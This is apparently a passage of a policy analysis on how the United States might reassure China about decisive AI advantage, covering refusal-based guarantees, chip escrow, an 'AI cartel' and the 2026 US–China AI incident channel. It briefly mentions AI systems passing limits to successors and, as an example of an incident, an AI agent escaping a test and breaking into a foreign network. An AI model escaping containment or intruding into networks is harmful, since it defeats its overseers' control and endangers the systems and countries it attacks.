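The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as designing decisive weapons, or that refuse to use those abilities even when the government orders them to.

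A believable guarantee of this kind would solve the commitment problem, but nobody yet knows how to provide one. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests. China would need proof that the systems it knew about had the promised limits and that the United States had no secret ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. A harmless system might still make a scientific discovery that people could turn into a weapon.

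The guarantee would also have to hold for later AI systems. A system that refused to help with an attack might help build a successor that did not refuse, so each generation would have to pass the limits on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could itself be dangerous, because developers may need to change a system's goals to correct mistakes, and the same method could make bad principles permanent.

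### Proposals from diplomacy to escrow

For the near future, Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures, the most familiar of which is diplomacy. A private assurance proves little because a government gives up nothing by making it, but repeated meetings let each side check whether the other's aims are changing. They also let American officials find out whether their assurances are working before it is too late.

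Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their systems should behave. This would take little effort, and foreign governments could read the text, but the commitment would be fairly easy to reverse. The US government has already shown that it can order Anthropic to withdraw a model, so Beijing might reasonably assume that Washington could also order a change to a specification. Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for any such change, and audits if the government removes a limit.

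Proposed institutional reforms would make it harder for a president to act alone. Congress could demand a say before a first strike, and the Pentagon could stop using the form of secrecy that restricts information about its most sensitive programmes to a handful of legislators. New laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations "lasting more than a week" and involving members of the armed forces, but an AI-run attack might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

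The stronger proposals are speculative:

- **Escrow.** The United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which could sit in another country while American companies used them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a violation.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and neither side could trick them.
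- **Automatic degradation.** A mechanism would disable important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if it detected an American first strike.

All three have serious problems. A country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take back its deposit, although it would have to do so while attacking. A false alarm, which an enemy might try to cause, could trigger automatic degradation and leave the United States defenceless. A simpler limit, such as a missile that switches itself off over a certain country, would be easier to build and agree on than a machine that has to determine who started a war.

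Holding chips in escrow abroad also conflicts with protecting them. Chips that the host country could easily destroy would be a more convincing deposit, but an attacker might also find them easy to destroy. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed how exposed computing capacity abroad can be.

### Patell and Guest's estimate of feasibility

Patell and Guest argue only that restraint deserves comparison with the other strategies, not that it is the best one. If a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage for trampling, they think reassurance would be very difficult and might require technical breakthroughs as well as a large political effort. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the most speculative measures today, and they are not sure that it should.

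They think reassurance is more likely to work on a rival that is unsure about the advantage or about American intentions. It only has to keep the rival's fear below the level that would lead it to attack, and it may not have to be permanent if the rival expects to catch up. In the worked example, a slightly better than even chance of restraint was enough.

That example, however, assumes a kind of restraint that costs the rival nothing. Patell and Guest's promise covers only a country's survival. The United States could keep it and still win every dispute over trade, technology or Taiwan. The declining states Fearon describes often feared such a peace more than an invasion, so Chinese leaders might believe the promise and still want to stop the American project. A broader promise would reassure them more, but Washington would be less willing to make it and more tempted to break it.

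### The AI cartel

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think traditional arms control cannot work for AI because AI falls into a "dead zone". Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need deep access to tell whether a country was cheating, and that access would expose its commercial and military secrets. Governments accept nuclear inspections more easily because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

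This is a much more pessimistic view of inspection than Katzke and Futerman's, who expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian work. The two views differ mainly over what inspectors would be looking for. Inspectors may be able to confirm that nobody is running an enormous training project even if they cannot confirm that a particular model has no military use.

Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make military AI easier to recognise. An "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies would agree on standards for putting AI into weapons, such as special hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety procedures. Their example is a cargo ship that AI could turn into a crewless missile carrier. If military ships had to carry a recognisable marker, a rival would have less reason to fear every cargo ship.

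The proposal is called a "cartel" because membership would be selective and would serve its members' interests. Companies have joined restrictive groups to charge higher prices, stay in valuable markets or get government help with the cost of compliance. The two governments would benefit from knowing more about each other's forces without having to open all their laboratories.

A cartel might make a commercial launch less alarming, because a model without military markers would be officially civilian. But a government planning a surprise would have a strong reason to leave the markers off, and armed forces could still use an unmarked commercial model. The proposal also assumes that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and notice each other's breakthroughs quickly, so it would help least if one power suddenly gained a large lead.

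### The US–China talks

The United States and China held their planned talks on AI in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, a few days before President Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

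Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said the two sides would not need to trust each other first, only to accept that they shared some weaknesses.

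At the summit that followed, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. Their governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The military agreement may matter as much as the AI channel, since officers would probably be the first to deal with a suspected attack on a data centre.

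Two months later, the channel was still mostly an intention. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as a way to give rapid warning of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also wanted the talks to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It also found that they had not announced a date for the November round. China's public summary did not mention assessing models before deployment.

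Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions could reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake. But it does not address a deliberate preventive attack, which human leaders would order. New American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Such restrictions undermine efforts to reassure China because they make it harder for the country to catch up peacefully.

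A direct line helps only if somebody answers. Lim and Kok recall that after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani thinks the alert system would be easy to achieve but doubts it would do much to reduce competition. The proposal also leaves out private companies, which would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong.

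### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Two wider initiatives followed in November. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither did the governments of the United States and China, the two countries most likely to fear each other's AI.

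On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Trump had rejected global AI rules four days earlier. A framework without the United States could still set standards for other countries but could not reassure China about American intentions.

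### Notice of a capability jump

None of these initiatives, as their sponsors have publicly described them, requires a government to warn others of a capability jump. The US–China channel and the Paris Call both deal with incidents. That word fits an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign network, but nobody would naturally use it to report a training run that far exceeds expectations. The US and China have not defined the term, so they could still include major advances.

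Bessent's idea of assessing models before deployment comes closest. If American and Chinese officials told each other even the general results of such assessments, each would learn of a major advance before the public did. Bessent has not proposed exchanging results, and China has not publicly agreed to discuss it.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. They did not have to reveal how the missiles worked. A similar rule for AI would need a threshold for giving notice that both sides could recognise, perhaps based on agreed tests, and companies would have to report to their own governments early enough for those governments to give notice.

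The best time to notify a rival government is probably after the developer has trained a system and stored copies of it safely, but before the public launch. An attack could no longer prevent the system from being built, and the rival's officials would have a few days to ask questions before their leaders had to react in public. But if the system were about to start building its own successor, the rival would learn from the notice how little time it had left to act.
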